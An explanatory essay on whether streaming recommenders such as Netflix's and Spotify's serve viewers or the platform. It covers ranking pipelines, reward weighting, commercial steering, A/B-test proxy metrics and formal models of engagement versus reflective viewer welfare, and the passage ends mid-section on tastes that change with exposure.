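# Whether streaming recommendations serve the viewer or the platform

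## What streaming recommenders do and whose interests they affect

A streaming recommender is software that selects and orders the titles a service shows each subscriber. Netflix uses one for films and television series, and Spotify uses one for music. Both companies sell access to catalogues far larger than anyone can look through. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* by Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Netflix. The recommender narrows the catalogue to what fits on a screen, but how much the company earns or spends also depends on what people watch. Subscribers cannot tell whether a title is at the top of the page because it suits them or because it suits the company.

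### The homepage

The Netflix homepage opens with a billboard, a single title that spans the width of the screen. Rows with labels such as New on Netflix or Top Picks for You appear below it. The recommender determines which title gets the billboard, which rows appear and in what order, and which titles come first within each row.

The fullest public description of how these parts fit together is still *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two people then working at Netflix. It describes a page of about 40 rows, with up to 75 titles in each, and different algorithms behind different kinds of row. One algorithm orders the entire catalogue for each member. Netflix draws its genre rows from that ordering, so two people can open a row called Suspenseful Movies and find completely different films. Another algorithm lists titles similar to something the member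 has watched. A separate algorithm assembles the page from tens of thousands of possible rows, weighing relevance against variety, because households share accounts and moods change from one evening to the next. Netflix also personalises the artwork and the facts beside a title, so one member might read that a film won an Oscar and another that it resembles something they saw last week.

Forty rows of 75 titles make 3,000 slots, but viewers look at very few of them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles and at perhaps three of those in detail. More recently, Zielnicki and colleagues found that most people who use the recommendations choose from the first five titles in the first five rows, and that the vast majority of the resulting viewing comes from the first ten titles in the first ten rows. Almost no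 subscribers will see a film in the twentieth row, even though it is available to all of them.

### The 80% figure

Accounts of Netflix often include the claim that recommendations produce 80% of its viewing. The number comes from a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed", with search accounting for the rest. They attributed two of every three hours streamed to the homepage alone. Later accounts changed what the number measured. Axios' *How Netflix knows what you want* (2017) gave it as four out of five shows watched, and an article on the technology site MobileSyrup gave it as the 80% of subscribers who trust and follow the algorithm. The 2015 paper supports only the claim about hours.

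*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, November 2026) repeats the figure, crediting the recommender with about 80% of the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of the year. All the researchers were Netflix employees during the project. The total hours are current and match Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), but the source cited for the 80% is the 2015 paper. Since then, daily viewing has grown about fivefold, from 100 million hours to more than 500 million, and Netflix has added advertising, live events and a new television homepage. The recommender's share may have held up despite these changes, but a citation to 2015 is not evidence that it did.

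It is also unclear what should count as a recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt included the Continue Watching row, which lists half-finished films and series, among the recommender's products, but Zielnicki and colleagues do not treat it as a recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's 80% figure therefore presumably includes people who came back for the next episode of something they had already chosen.

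Recommendations can influence viewing that would have happened without them. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers and simulated replacing the service's recommendations with randomly chosen titles. The chance that a subscriber watched anything on a given day fell by 16% in the simulation, so on this estimate most of the viewing that recommendations influence would have happened anyway. In the same model, recommending a title roughly triples the chance that an average viewer picks it. The recommender therefore has a modest effect on whether people watch anything and a larger effect on which titles they choose, which would matter to a company that wants to promote particular titles.

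### How services earn and spend

Netflix earns most of its revenue from monthly fees, which ranged from the equivalent of $1 to $37 at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual filing with the US securities regulator. A subscriber who watches two hours a month pays the same as one on the same plan who watches eighty. The company needs both to keep paying from month to month, which the industry calls retention.

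Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that a change to Netflix's product that raised revenue essentially had to raise the value members got from the product, because the company's revenue at the time came exclusively from fees and members could cancel whenever they liked. They estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, largely by reducing cancellations.

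Netflix's revenue no longer comes exclusively from subscriptions. The company now sells a cheaper plan with adverts, which earn money only while someone is watching, so extra viewing hours on that plan bring in revenue directly. Advertising brought in just over $1.5 billion of Netflix's $45.2 billion revenue in 2025, or about 3%, according to its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company had forecast about $3 billion from advertising for 2026, but in October it cut that to about $2.7 billion out of some $51.1 billion, as reported in Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026). That would raise advertising's share to about 5%, so the 2015 argument still applies to nearly all of Netflix's revenue.

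Video and music services pay for content differently. A video service pays for most of its catalogue in advance, either by licensing titles from other companies for a set period or by making its own. Netflix describes its content costs as "largely fixed in nature". Originals, which are titles a service produces or brands as its own, carry some continuing expenses, such as payments to writers' and actors' guilds, but one more play of a film adds very little to the service's costs. Music services typically pay a share of their revenue to record labels, publishers and other rights holders, divided largely according to plays. If two tracks carry different royalty terms, the service saves money whenever a listener hears the cheaper one.

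A video service has other reasons to care which title people choose. Studios can withdraw a licensed series, sometimes at short notice, or ask for more money when the contract ends. Netflix tells investors that original and exclusive programming helps it stand out from competitors and attract and keep members. Some titles also benefit a service in ways that viewing hours do not measure. Netflix expected live programming to take just over 5% of its content spending in 2026 and supply about 1% of viewing hours. Yet live events accounted for six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the previous five years.

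An hour of a subscriber's viewing can be worth more or less to the company depending on what they watch. A service engages in commercial steering when it ranks titles partly by what they earn or cost, not just by how well it predicts they will suit the viewer. Self-preferencing is commercial steering in favour of the service's own productions.

### What counts as the viewer's interest

It is hard to define what it means for a recommender to serve the viewer. One answer is that people's interests show in what they play. Services have a vast amount of this evidence, called engagement, which means recorded use such as plays, hours watched and days with a play. Engagement reflects what people do when nobody is asking them, such as leaving a documentary in the saved list and playing a dating show. But people mostly play what a service has put in front of them, so their plays partly reflect the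 recommender's earlier choices.

Another way to judge what serves viewers is by what they say they like, in ratings, surveys and the thumbs-up button. When Netflix posted DVDs to its customers, it treated recommendation largely as predicting how many stars a person would give a film. After the move to streaming, it came to rely far more on viewing records. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt openly distrusted what customers ask for, writing that customers request as much choice as possible but do better with a few compelling options. They compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People tend to think the list containing the original version of the show is better, but the other list, which leaned more on popular titles, won when Netflix tested both on its members. Winning in such a test means more viewing or fewer cancellations. The example shows that what people say they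 prefer can differ from what they play, but it does not settle which was in their interest.

User interest in the full sense is what a viewer would choose on reflection and be glad to have watched. Viewing logs don't record this, so a service would have to ask people afterwards, and some would give answers that make them look good.

YouTube is a well-known example of the gap between playing a video and being glad to have watched it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI* that around 2011 and 2012 YouTube stopped optimising mainly for clicks and began optimising for watch time. On one account, this helped viewers, since clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and people tend to finish videos they find worthwhile. On another, it helped YouTube, since longer sessions hold more adverts. Gamba and colleagues point out that both accounts can be true. They regard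 it as unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention without their valuing them later. Netflix has the same difficulty measuring satisfaction, though the revenue account applies to it only in part because it depends on advertising much less than YouTube does.

Netflix's researchers describe their system similarly. Aridor and colleagues write that it optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention. A proxy is something a company can measure quickly and optimises in place of a goal that is slower to measure or cannot be observed directly. Retention is itself only a proxy for the user's interests, because people also keep subscriptions out of habit, for one series, or because someone else in the house wants them. Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers,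 but they decline to make precise claims about that benefit.

### A schematic formula

The commercial motive and the measurement problem are easier to keep apart with a formula:

**score = predicted value to the viewer + *w* × commercial value to the service**

In a simplified model, the service ranks titles by a score equal to each title's value to the viewer plus *w* times its commercial value. Commercial value is what the service gains or saves if the viewer plays this title rather than another. At *w* = 0 the ranking depends on the viewer alone. The model is illustrative and is not any company's published code. Real services chain many models together, and a commercial preference could enter just as easily through a reserved billboard slot or an extra row as through the score.

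The formula makes the 2015 argument about subscriptions more exact. Suppose a title's commercial value is *k* times its predicted value to the viewer, because pleasing people is the only way the company makes money. Then the score is (1 + *wk*) times the predicted value, and the titles stay in the same order for any positive *w* and *k*. A commercial weight changes the ranking only if titles differ in commercial value for some reason other than how much the viewer would value them, such as royalty terms or ownership.

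Suppose a subscriber opens the homepage and finds an original thriller series on the billboard, while a licensed film she would have loved is in the fifteenth row. On reflection, she would rate the film 8 and the series 5. At least three faults could have produced this page.

With a **wrong prediction**, the service is trying to estimate the right thing and gives no weight to commercial gain, but it puts the film at 4 and the series at 6. A common cause is popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to over-recommend popular titles because it has more data on them. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, the system recommends a hit whenever its evidence about a less popular title is too weak. The service would be better off without this error.

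A recommender that ranks titles by predicted hours watched puts engagement in place of the viewer's interest, even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose a viewer would finish either an eight-hour series or a two-hour film. The system ranks the series higher because it is longer, without anyone at the company having decided to favour it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt knew of this difficulty. They wrote that counting hours gives "far too much credit to multiseason shows", while counting distinct titles perhaps favours films too much.

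**A commercial weight above zero.** This time the system correctly predicts her values, 8 for the film and 5 for the series, but a play of the series is worth 4 to the service and a play of the film is worth nothing extra. The series scores 5 + 4*w*, so it overtakes the film once *w* passes 0.75. In general, a title moves ahead of one the viewer would prefer when *w* times the gap in commercial value exceeds the gap in predicted value. A small weight therefore reorders only near-ties. At *w* = 0.05, the series could displace a film she valued at 5.1, but not one she valued at 5.3. She would hardly notice the difference, but the studio behind the displaced film would lose the play. If the service made the same swap for millions of subscribers, the studio could lose a lot while each viewer lost almost nothing.

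The page looks identical in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common. More data and better models would correct the wrong prediction. They would also make a system that optimizes for viewing hours more effective at increasing them, and they would not change *w*. Over time, one fault can also lead to another. If a service promotes an original on the billboard for a month, the original collects plays, and the recommender learns from those plays. Even if the service then set *w* to zero, the original might keep its place because it had become popular and the system had a lot of data about it.

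## How a service turns viewing records into a ranking

Netflix derives the predicted value in the formula above from records of what members did with earlier recommendations. It scores each outcome by how good or bad it was, trains models to predict those scores for any member and title, and arranges the titles with high predictions into rows. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company tests it on a sample of members. Engineers make judgements at every step, and their decision about how much each kind of action should count most affects whose interests the page serves.

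### Logged actions and training labels

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, describing a homepage system that Netflix has tested on its members. Each training record has three parts. The context covers the member's history and details such as language, device and time of day. The page lists the rows and titles that Netflix showed, in order, and the feedback covers what the member then did. Because Netflix records the page, it can distinguish a title that someone passed over from one that never appeared on their screen.

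The viewing history contains deliberate signals, such as plays, thumbs-up and additions to a saved list, and incidental ones, such as watching a trailer or opening a details page. Netflix shortens each event to a few codes. If someone watched *Orange Is the New Black* for 50 minutes 30 days ago, the record has one code each for the title, the kind of action, how long ago it happened and how long it lasted.

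An internal reward system converts the feedback into a number for every title the member saw. A series that someone binge-watched in one night earns more than a film they watched for ten minutes, and a title they abandoned earns a negative number. Wang and colleagues give this order without the values. The sign of the reward becomes the label that the model learns to predict, good or bad, and its size becomes the weight of that example in training. For a reward *r*, the model's penalty is

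**penalty = −|*r*| × log(probability the model gave to the correct label)**

so a mistake about a binge costs more than a mistake about a short play.

An invented example shows how the weights alter a ranking. Netflix shows title X to 100 similar members, of whom 10 binge it and 90 abandon it, and title Y to another 100, of whom 20 watch briefly and 80 abandon it. If every outcome has a weight of 1, the penalty is lowest when the model scores each title at its share of good outcomes, which is 0.10 for X and 0.20 for Y. If a binge has a weight of 9 and every other outcome stays at 1, the score with the lowest penalty rises to 90/(90 + 90), or 0.50, for X and stays at 0.20 for Y, so X now ranks above Y.

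Netflix also adds randomly picked titles to the training data and labels them as bad. Rarely shown titles appear as these bad examples far more often than as successes, so the model learns to score them somewhat lower. Wang and colleagues value this effect because it stops niche titles from reaching the page because of a few lucky plays. Some popularity bias is therefore a deliberate precaution, though the usual cause is a shortage of data.

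### From a catalogue to a page

Running a large model over thousands of titles on every visit would be slow, so a conventional recommender first picks a smaller set of candidates with a method that needs less computation. A title left out at this stage cannot appear on the page, even if a later model would have scored it highly. In the Netflix system that Aridor and colleagues studied in 2025, rankers then ordered the titles within each row, and a page-generation algorithm chose the rows and their order.

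The best row for a given position depends on the rows around it. A Continue Watching row near the top has what Wang and colleagues call high stopping power, because people tend to resume what they have started instead of browsing the rows below. Netflix often builds the page a few rows at a time, so what a member does with the first rows can change the later ones during the same visit.

Fixed rules override the scores. Netflix removes duplicates, allows only comedies in comedy rows and can pin a row to a particular place. In one example from *GenPage*, the software puts a row of popular games in second position by blocking every other row from that position. A service could pin a row for commercial reasons regardless of its score, though it might also do so to help people find a new feature.

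Wang and colleagues also trained an experimental version by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole pages and learns from a score for each one. They added rules to that score, including one that "business-critical rows or entities" should not appear too low. They don't list what counts as business-critical. If the category includes titles that matter because of the money they earn or save, the rule amounts to building a positive *w* into the training. Netflix had not yet tried this version on members when the paper came out in June 2026.

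### From star ratings to sequence models

While Netflix was still predicting star ratings, it offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions by 10%. The method most associated with that period is matrix factorisation, which starts from a table with a row for each member and a column for each title. Each cell holds that member's rating of that title, if they gave one, and nearly all are empty.

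The method fills the gaps by giving every member *u* a short list of numbers, *p*, and every title *i* a list of the same length, *q*. The predicted rating is the sum of the products of matching entries:

**predicted rating = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*q*ₖ**

Training adjusts all the lists until the predictions come close to the ratings members gave, usually with a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from simply memorising those ratings. Suppose *k* is 2 and a member's list is (1.5, 0.5). A film with the list (2, 1) gets a prediction of 3.5 stars, and a film with (0.5, 3) gets 2.25. No one assigns meanings to the numbers, although one of them might end up tracking something like a taste for action films.

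The method works because it has to compress the data. A table of two million members and 7,000 titles has 14 billion cells. A model with 50 numbers for each member and each title holds only about 100 million numbers, so it has to rely on patterns of taste that many people share.

Netflix never used the winning algorithm from its competition, partly because streaming had changed the business by then, according to *Movie recommendations and the time-shifted self*, a post on kottke.org. Matrix factorisation lasted longer, and Zielnicki and colleagues treat it as Netflix's method of a decade ago and use it as a benchmark for the current system. Its main weakness is that it gives each member one fixed list, regardless of the order in which they watched things. Someone who watches cartoons with a child at five o'clock and thrillers alone at eleven gets the same list at both times.

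Sequence models treat a viewing history more like a sentence, in which order and context matter. Zielnicki and colleagues built one to analyse Netflix viewing, which computes a member's current taste from the titles that person has watched. It uses a simple form of attention, a weighted average of past events in which the weights depend on the context. The model needs no stored list for each member, so its size grows with the number of titles, not the number of members.

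In 2025, Netflix's engineers Hsiao, Feng and Lamkhede described a much larger model of this kind, which they called a foundation model. Netflix had previously trained many specialised models for different rows and pages. Feng (2025) explained in a conference talk, *One model to rule recommendations*, that the foundation model learns from members' histories once and other models reuse what it has learned. It trains by predicting what a member will do next, up to several interactions ahead. *Foundation Model for Large-Scale Personalized Recommendation*, a case study by the software vendor ZenML, puts the training data at hundreds of billions of interactions. In a later summary, ZenML reports that over two and a half years the model grew from millions to billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

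*GenPage* replaces the separate row and title rankers with one transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. It takes the member's history as its prompt and generates the homepage row by row and title by title. For the live test, Netflix still supplied it with candidates from the older system. The best variant raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24%, which Wang and colleagues rank among the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. In their offline experiments, giving the model more and better-organised information about members cut its error by about 6.9%, while making it seven and a half times larger cut the error by about 1.3%.

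The live test also unintentionally changed the mix of titles that people saw, for instance between new and established titles and between series and films. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model personalises more precisely and so exposes flaws in parts kept from the old system, such as the rewards. A stronger model follows its rewards more closely, including any mistakes in them.

### Why services do not train on retention

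Netflix would avoid many of these mistakes if it could reward the recommender directly for keeping subscribers. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe retention as the outcome the company ultimately wants to raise, but they conclude that optimising for it alone is impractical.

This is difficult partly because a monthly subscriber decides whether to renew only once a month. Someone who opens Netflix on 20 evenings and looks at 15 titles each time sees 300 recommendations before the next payment, and the service can't tell from that payment which of them helped. Most people would have renewed anyway, and some leave because they have lost a job or finished the one series they came for. Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google describe a similar problem with return visits to a platform, which are harder to optimise for than immediate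 engagement because they are sparse and provide a weak signal.

Even a large experiment may not detect a useful change. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

***n* = (*z* + 0.84)² × 2*ω* / *τ*²**

Here *τ* is the size of the effect, *ω* is how much the outcome varies between people, and *z* is the threshold for statistical significance, 1.645 for a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. Suppose 98% of members renew each month and a better recommender saves one extra member in 10,000. Then *ω* is 0.98 × 0.02, *τ* is 0.0001, and each group needs about 24 million people. Across 300 million members, the improvement would keep 30,000 subscribers a month, a worthwhile gain. But in the Netflix testing programme that Chou analysed, the typical group had about five million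 people and the largest about 25 million.

Netflix trains on a proxy reward, a score for each recommendation that Pan and colleagues write as a function of whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. The simplest version gives one point for a play and nothing otherwise. They call this a strong baseline but warn that optimizing for it too heavily promotes clickbait, which may harm satisfaction later.

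Some of the feedback comes late or never. A member might try a series for a few minutes on the first day and take weeks to finish it, and not everyone presses a thumbs button afterwards. If Netflix waited for all the feedback, the recommender would fall out of date and do particularly badly with new titles. Pan and colleagues instead train a separate model to predict the missing actions from what the member has done so far, and put those predictions into the reward, so the recommender learns partly from predictions of whether people would have said they liked something.

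### How the weights decide the order

In this example with illustrative numbers, a service has one place left at the top of the page and two titles to choose from. Title A has a 0.30 chance of a play. People who play it watch for one hour on average, and 10% give it a thumbs-up. Title B has a 0.12 chance of a play, but people who play it watch for two hours on average, and 60% give it a thumbs-up.

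| | Plays per 1,000 members | Hours | Thumbs-up | Score by expected hours | Score if a thumbs-up counts as 2 extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title A | 300 | 300 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Title B | 120 | 240 | 72 | 0.24 | 0.384 |

A ranks above B on expected hours, 0.30 to 0.24. If each thumbs-up counts as two extra hours, A scores 0.30 × (1 + 0.10 × 2) = 0.36 and B scores 0.12 × (2 + 0.60 × 2) = 0.384, so B ranks first. If a thumbs-up counts as *t* extra hours, A scores 0.30 + 0.03*t* and B scores 0.24 + 0.072*t*, so B ranks first when *t* is above about 1.43.

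Both rankings use the same forecasts. For every 1,000 members, showing B instead of A loses 180 plays and 60 hours of viewing but gains 42 people who say they liked what they watched. Someone has to decide what the service is for before data can settle whether that is a good exchange. Raising *t* shifts the ranking from favouring the larger number of people who will watch A without much enthusiasm to favouring the smaller number who will like B.

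The weights also change over time. Aridor and colleagues list reweighting plays, viewing time and thumbs among the routine changes Netflix made to its recommender during two months of early 2025. Netflix does not publish the weights, so an outsider who sees A above B cannot tell why. Suppose A is an original. If *t* is 1, A leads by 0.33 to 0.312 on predicted value alone. If *t* is 2, A trails by 0.024, but a commercial bonus worth a minute and a half of expected viewing would put it ahead.

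### Testing on members and choosing a metric

Netflix checks its choice of reward with A/B tests, which split members at random between the current system and a new one. It runs thousands of these tests a year across the business. Engineers usually start offline, by checking how well a new model predicts past records. Pan and colleagues report that models which improve on this offline measure often perform no better than the current system, or even worse, when members use them. The usual cause, they write, is a reward that does not quite match long-term satisfaction, so the new model scores higher on the reward without serving members better. They then adjust the reward and test again.

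In *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, Rohde (2024) regards this as a weakness of the whole field. Companies measure A/B test results rigorously, but they have no principle for telling offline which proxy is better. A test's success then depends on whether someone happened to propose a better proxy. Pan and colleagues describe a process that fits this description fairly well, in which they form a hypothesis, define a reward, train a model and run a test.

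A service also has to choose which measure decides the winner of a test, since retention moves too little to settle most tests. Netflix's statisticians have made more progress on this problem because they can learn from past tests. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) looks for short-term measures that tended to rise in the same experiments as the long-term outcome. This is difficult because people who watch a lot are also more likely to stay subscribed. If one group in a test happens to contain more heavy viewers, both its viewing and its retention will look better, even if the change under test did nothing. Over many experiments, these chance differences make viewing look like a better proxy for retention than it is.

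For an experiment with *n* people split equally between two groups, the distortion is

**measured covariance = true covariance + (4/*n*) × covariance between individual members**

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The last term depends on the number of people in each experiment, so running more experiments of the same size does not remove it. Bibaut and colleagues estimate the term from member data and subtract it. They checked the method on 96 comparisons from Netflix tests. When they cut each experiment down to one million people, the apparent link between a short-term and a long-term measure was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction typically removed about 63% of the error.

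In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past tests of product changes, such as better recommendation algorithms, to estimate how much Netflix would have gained under different rules for choosing winners. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they picked the winner of each test with one part of the data and measured its benefit with the rest. A rule based on a new proxy metric would have raised the total gain in the north star metric by an estimated 33%. The evidence was suggestive at best, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the rule was easy to implement, and Netflix adopted it.

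In simulations, Chou found that when a company judges changes only by an imperfect proxy, even a good one, larger experiments make it more likely to launch changes that have no effect on the north star. Adding people to a test makes small movements in the proxy easier to detect, including those that don't affect the north star. Chou proposes averaging the two measures, with more weight on the north star as the experiment grows. In a Netflix programme with 15 tests, the best mix at the typical size gave 52% of the weight to a measure Chou calls clicks and 48% to one called plays. At the largest size, the best mix gave plays about 90%.

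That programme used plays as its north star metric, but plays are only a proxy for retention. A team can work to increase clicks because they predict plays, and the company values plays because they predict renewals. Even if both predictions are reasonably good, more clicks may not mean that viewers are getting what they would want on reflection. People at Netflix also describe the final goal differently. Pan and colleagues name retention, while Bibaut and colleagues give long-term revenue as an example. These goals stay close while subscription fees bring in nearly all the revenue, but they would diverge if advertising grew.

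### Longer horizons at Spotify

Spotify has tried training its recommendations on what listeners do over months. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that the company deployed to hundreds of millions of listeners. It estimates the value of the listening that could follow if someone takes to a show and keeps coming back, whereas an ordinary system might predict whether they will press play today. A show with few first plays but many loyal listeners can therefore be worth recommending.

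As with retention, it is hard to tell how much any one recommendation contributes to months of listening, because many recommendations and habits play a part. Maystre and colleagues address this by building into their model assumptions about how people return to podcasts. In offline experiments, these assumptions cut the data the model needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method. In A/B tests, the system did substantially better on long-term listening than the usual short-term approach.

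New shows are hard to rank because nobody has followed them for months yet. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), which also uses podcast data from Spotify, addresses this by updating its estimate of a show's long-term appeal as each day's listening data comes in. Shows vary widely in how well they keep listeners, even within a category, so a service cannot assume that a new comedy podcast will do as well as the average comedy podcast.

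Spotify's researchers, like Netflix, have since moved towards generative models. Two of their 2026 papers, which Wang and colleagues cite, concern a single language model for search and recommendation and a generative system for finding podcasts. Measuring listening over a longer period should make clickbait less rewarding, because people rarely return for months to something that disappointed them on the first day. But the reward still counts listening, so a podcast that someone plays every morning out of habit will score as well as one they would miss if it were gone.

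## When more viewing means a better-served viewer and when it does not

Someone who watches more of a streaming service may be enjoying it more, or may be finding it harder to stop. The viewing log looks much the same in both cases. Suppose a viewer is choosing between two series. She would watch three episodes of Series A and be glad of all of them, so each is worth +1 to her on reflection. She would also be glad of the first episode of Series B, but would then watch five more on impulse, each worth −0.3, while wishing she had gone to bed.

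| | Episodes watched | Value on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Series B | 6 | 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 |

A recommender that ranks by viewing puts Series B first because the viewer watches twice as much of it, even though she later judges that she would have been better off not watching television at all.

### Two selves sharing one viewer

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled this conflict formally. They treat each person as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to what has just been on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows how the impulsive self tends to behave. They take the reflective self's preferences to be the person's own.

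In the model, a viewer watches one episode after another. With probability *p*, an episode hooks her impulsive self, and she watches the next one without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective self chooses whether to go on. With probability *q*, she is still interested enough after an episode to get something out of another, which is then worth *v* to her. Once her interest runs out, further episodes that evening are worth nothing to her. Every episode also takes time, worth *c*, that she could have spent on something else.

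Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) episodes on average, and each of them leaves her better off by *v* − *c*. Impulse then carries her through another *p*/(1 − *p*) episodes on average, at a cost of *c* each. This gives

**episodes watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)**

**value on reflection = (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *pc*/(1 − *p*)**

Both series fit the model if *v* is 1.3 and *c* is 0.3. For Series A, *q* is 2/3 and *p* is 0, so she watches three episodes on average and then stops. For Series B, *q* is 0 and *p* is 5/6, so on average she watches one episode she wants and five she doesn't.

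If nothing ever hooks the viewer (*p* = 0), a longer session means her interest lasted longer, and the service can safely take viewing time as a sign that she is well served. If *p* is above zero, a longer session might come from more interest or more impulse, and a service that sees only how long she watched cannot tell which.

The reflective self also decides whether to start watching at all, and starts only if the evening as a whole looks worthwhile. A viewer who knew how Series B would affect her would refuse to start it. Suppose the service made the series slightly easier to stop watching, so that she watched an average of 3.3 episodes on impulse instead of five. The total would be 1 − 3.3 × 0.3, or just above zero, and she would be just willing to start. She would then watch 4.3 episodes on average, still more than the three of Series A.

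Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when a service can adjust only how hard its content is to put down, a quality they call moreishness. At the level that produces the most viewing, the viewer gets no net benefit by her own considered judgment. If the service raises moreishness any further, she quits. The company would therefore see engagement climb with each increase and then drop suddenly to zero.

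This argument holds even if the platform isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make people happy, but which goes wrong because it infers their preferences from their behaviour, like a host who keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep eating them. A service with *w* at zero could make the same mistake.

The argument depends on trusting viewers' later judgment over their choices in the moment. Someone who binges a dating show and calls it a waste of time the next day may regret watching it, or may just be embarrassed to have enjoyed it. If the enjoyment was real, −0.3 is the wrong value for those five episodes, and the gap between viewing and the viewer's interests shrinks.

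### When viewing is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that ranking by viewing works well when no title is very hard to put down and all titles are worth roughly the same per episode. Suppose no title has more than a 5% chance of hooking the viewer, the value of an episode stays within 0.05 of 1.3, and the page that is best for her would lead her to watch three episodes. By their formula, ranking by viewing then reduces the value she gets by at most about 0.37, out of a total of about 3.

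Ranking by viewing can fail viewers for reasons other than moreishness. A title can hold someone's interest for longer while giving them less per episode, as when a ten-part documentary covers a crime less well than a two-hour film would have. Even a viewer with perfect self-control would be worse off.

Not every gripping series is bad for its viewers, either. Suppose Series A gains cliffhangers that hook the viewer but also make the episodes she wants to watch more enjoyable, raising *v* by 0.4 × *p*.

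| Chance that an episode hooks her | Episodes watched | Value on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.93 | 16 | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows of the table, more viewing means a better-served viewer, but after that it means a worse-served one. Choosing the winner of an A/B test by viewing would therefore give the right answer at the top of the table and the wrong one further down, and the test results would look equally good in both cases.

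Similarly, a longer list of titles gives the viewer's reflective self better options but makes it less likely to do the choosing. In an extension of the model, the viewer chooses from several titles, and any of them might catch her impulsive self before she has compared them. If each title has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five titles and 65% with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a service that sets the length of the list to maximize engagement tends to show more titles than is best for the viewer, though they also constructed a case in which it shows too few.

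More viewing doesn't necessarily mean a better-served viewer, even when a recommender has a more sophisticated target. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a recommender that also aims to make people curious, using a measure that matched what people in a survey said they felt. In a large experiment at a major video-streaming platform, the recommender increased engagement compared with the platform's latest system. That increase could come from curiosity leading people to films they come to love, or from people pressing play just to find out what a teasing description left out.

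A service needs evidence from outside the session to tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards how satisfied they were and comparing the answers with how long they watched. If impulse tends to outlast interest, the longest sessions will eventually be the least satisfying. A service could also check whether people come back. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably moreish, because opening the app is a reflective choice.

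### Titles that a few people would love

Ranking by viewing can also fail people who never watch anything on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service that recommends two titles on each visit. Popular titles please most people moderately, while niche titles bore most people and delight a few. The viewer picks whichever title she would enjoy more, or does something else if neither appeals, and she never regrets her choice.

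The service counts a visit as a success if the viewer plays something. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche titles are rare enough, the service gets the most plays by recommending two popular titles on every visit, so it never finds out which viewers are the niche fans.

They compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular title and one niche title. The service goes back to showing two popular titles once a viewer's choices suggest that she isn't a fan of the niche title. If fans are very rare, it switches back the first time she passes over the niche title. With their numbers, about 84% of visits end in a play when both titles are popular, compared with about 76% of first visits when one is niche. Since most people see the niche title only once or twice, the lost plays barely reduce long-run engagement. For a service that values each visit 1% less than the one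 before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to viewers by 53.4%.

The two figures differ so much because a play counts once, whether the viewer quite likes the title or adores it. But the 53.4% depends on an extreme assumption about how much fans love niche titles. If one viewer in 100 is a fan, a niche title is worth 99 to that person and −1 to everyone else, while a popular title is worth 1. Nearly all the benefit goes to the one viewer in 100, and the other 99 get a slightly worse start. In simulations with a less artificial spread of tastes, Besbes and colleagues still found the conflict when few people liked niche titles.

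The 53.4% is therefore not an estimate of what Netflix subscribers are missing, but the model shows that a company could serve some of its viewers badly with almost no effect on its number of plays. Netflix's practice of adding random titles to its training data as bad examples adds to this risk, because it makes the recommender less likely to suggest titles that few people have tried.

### Tastes that change with exposure

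Besbes and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay fixed. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a model from the *Journal of Cultural Economics* (2026) in which tastes depend on what people have already heard or watched. In that model, people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, then tire of it.

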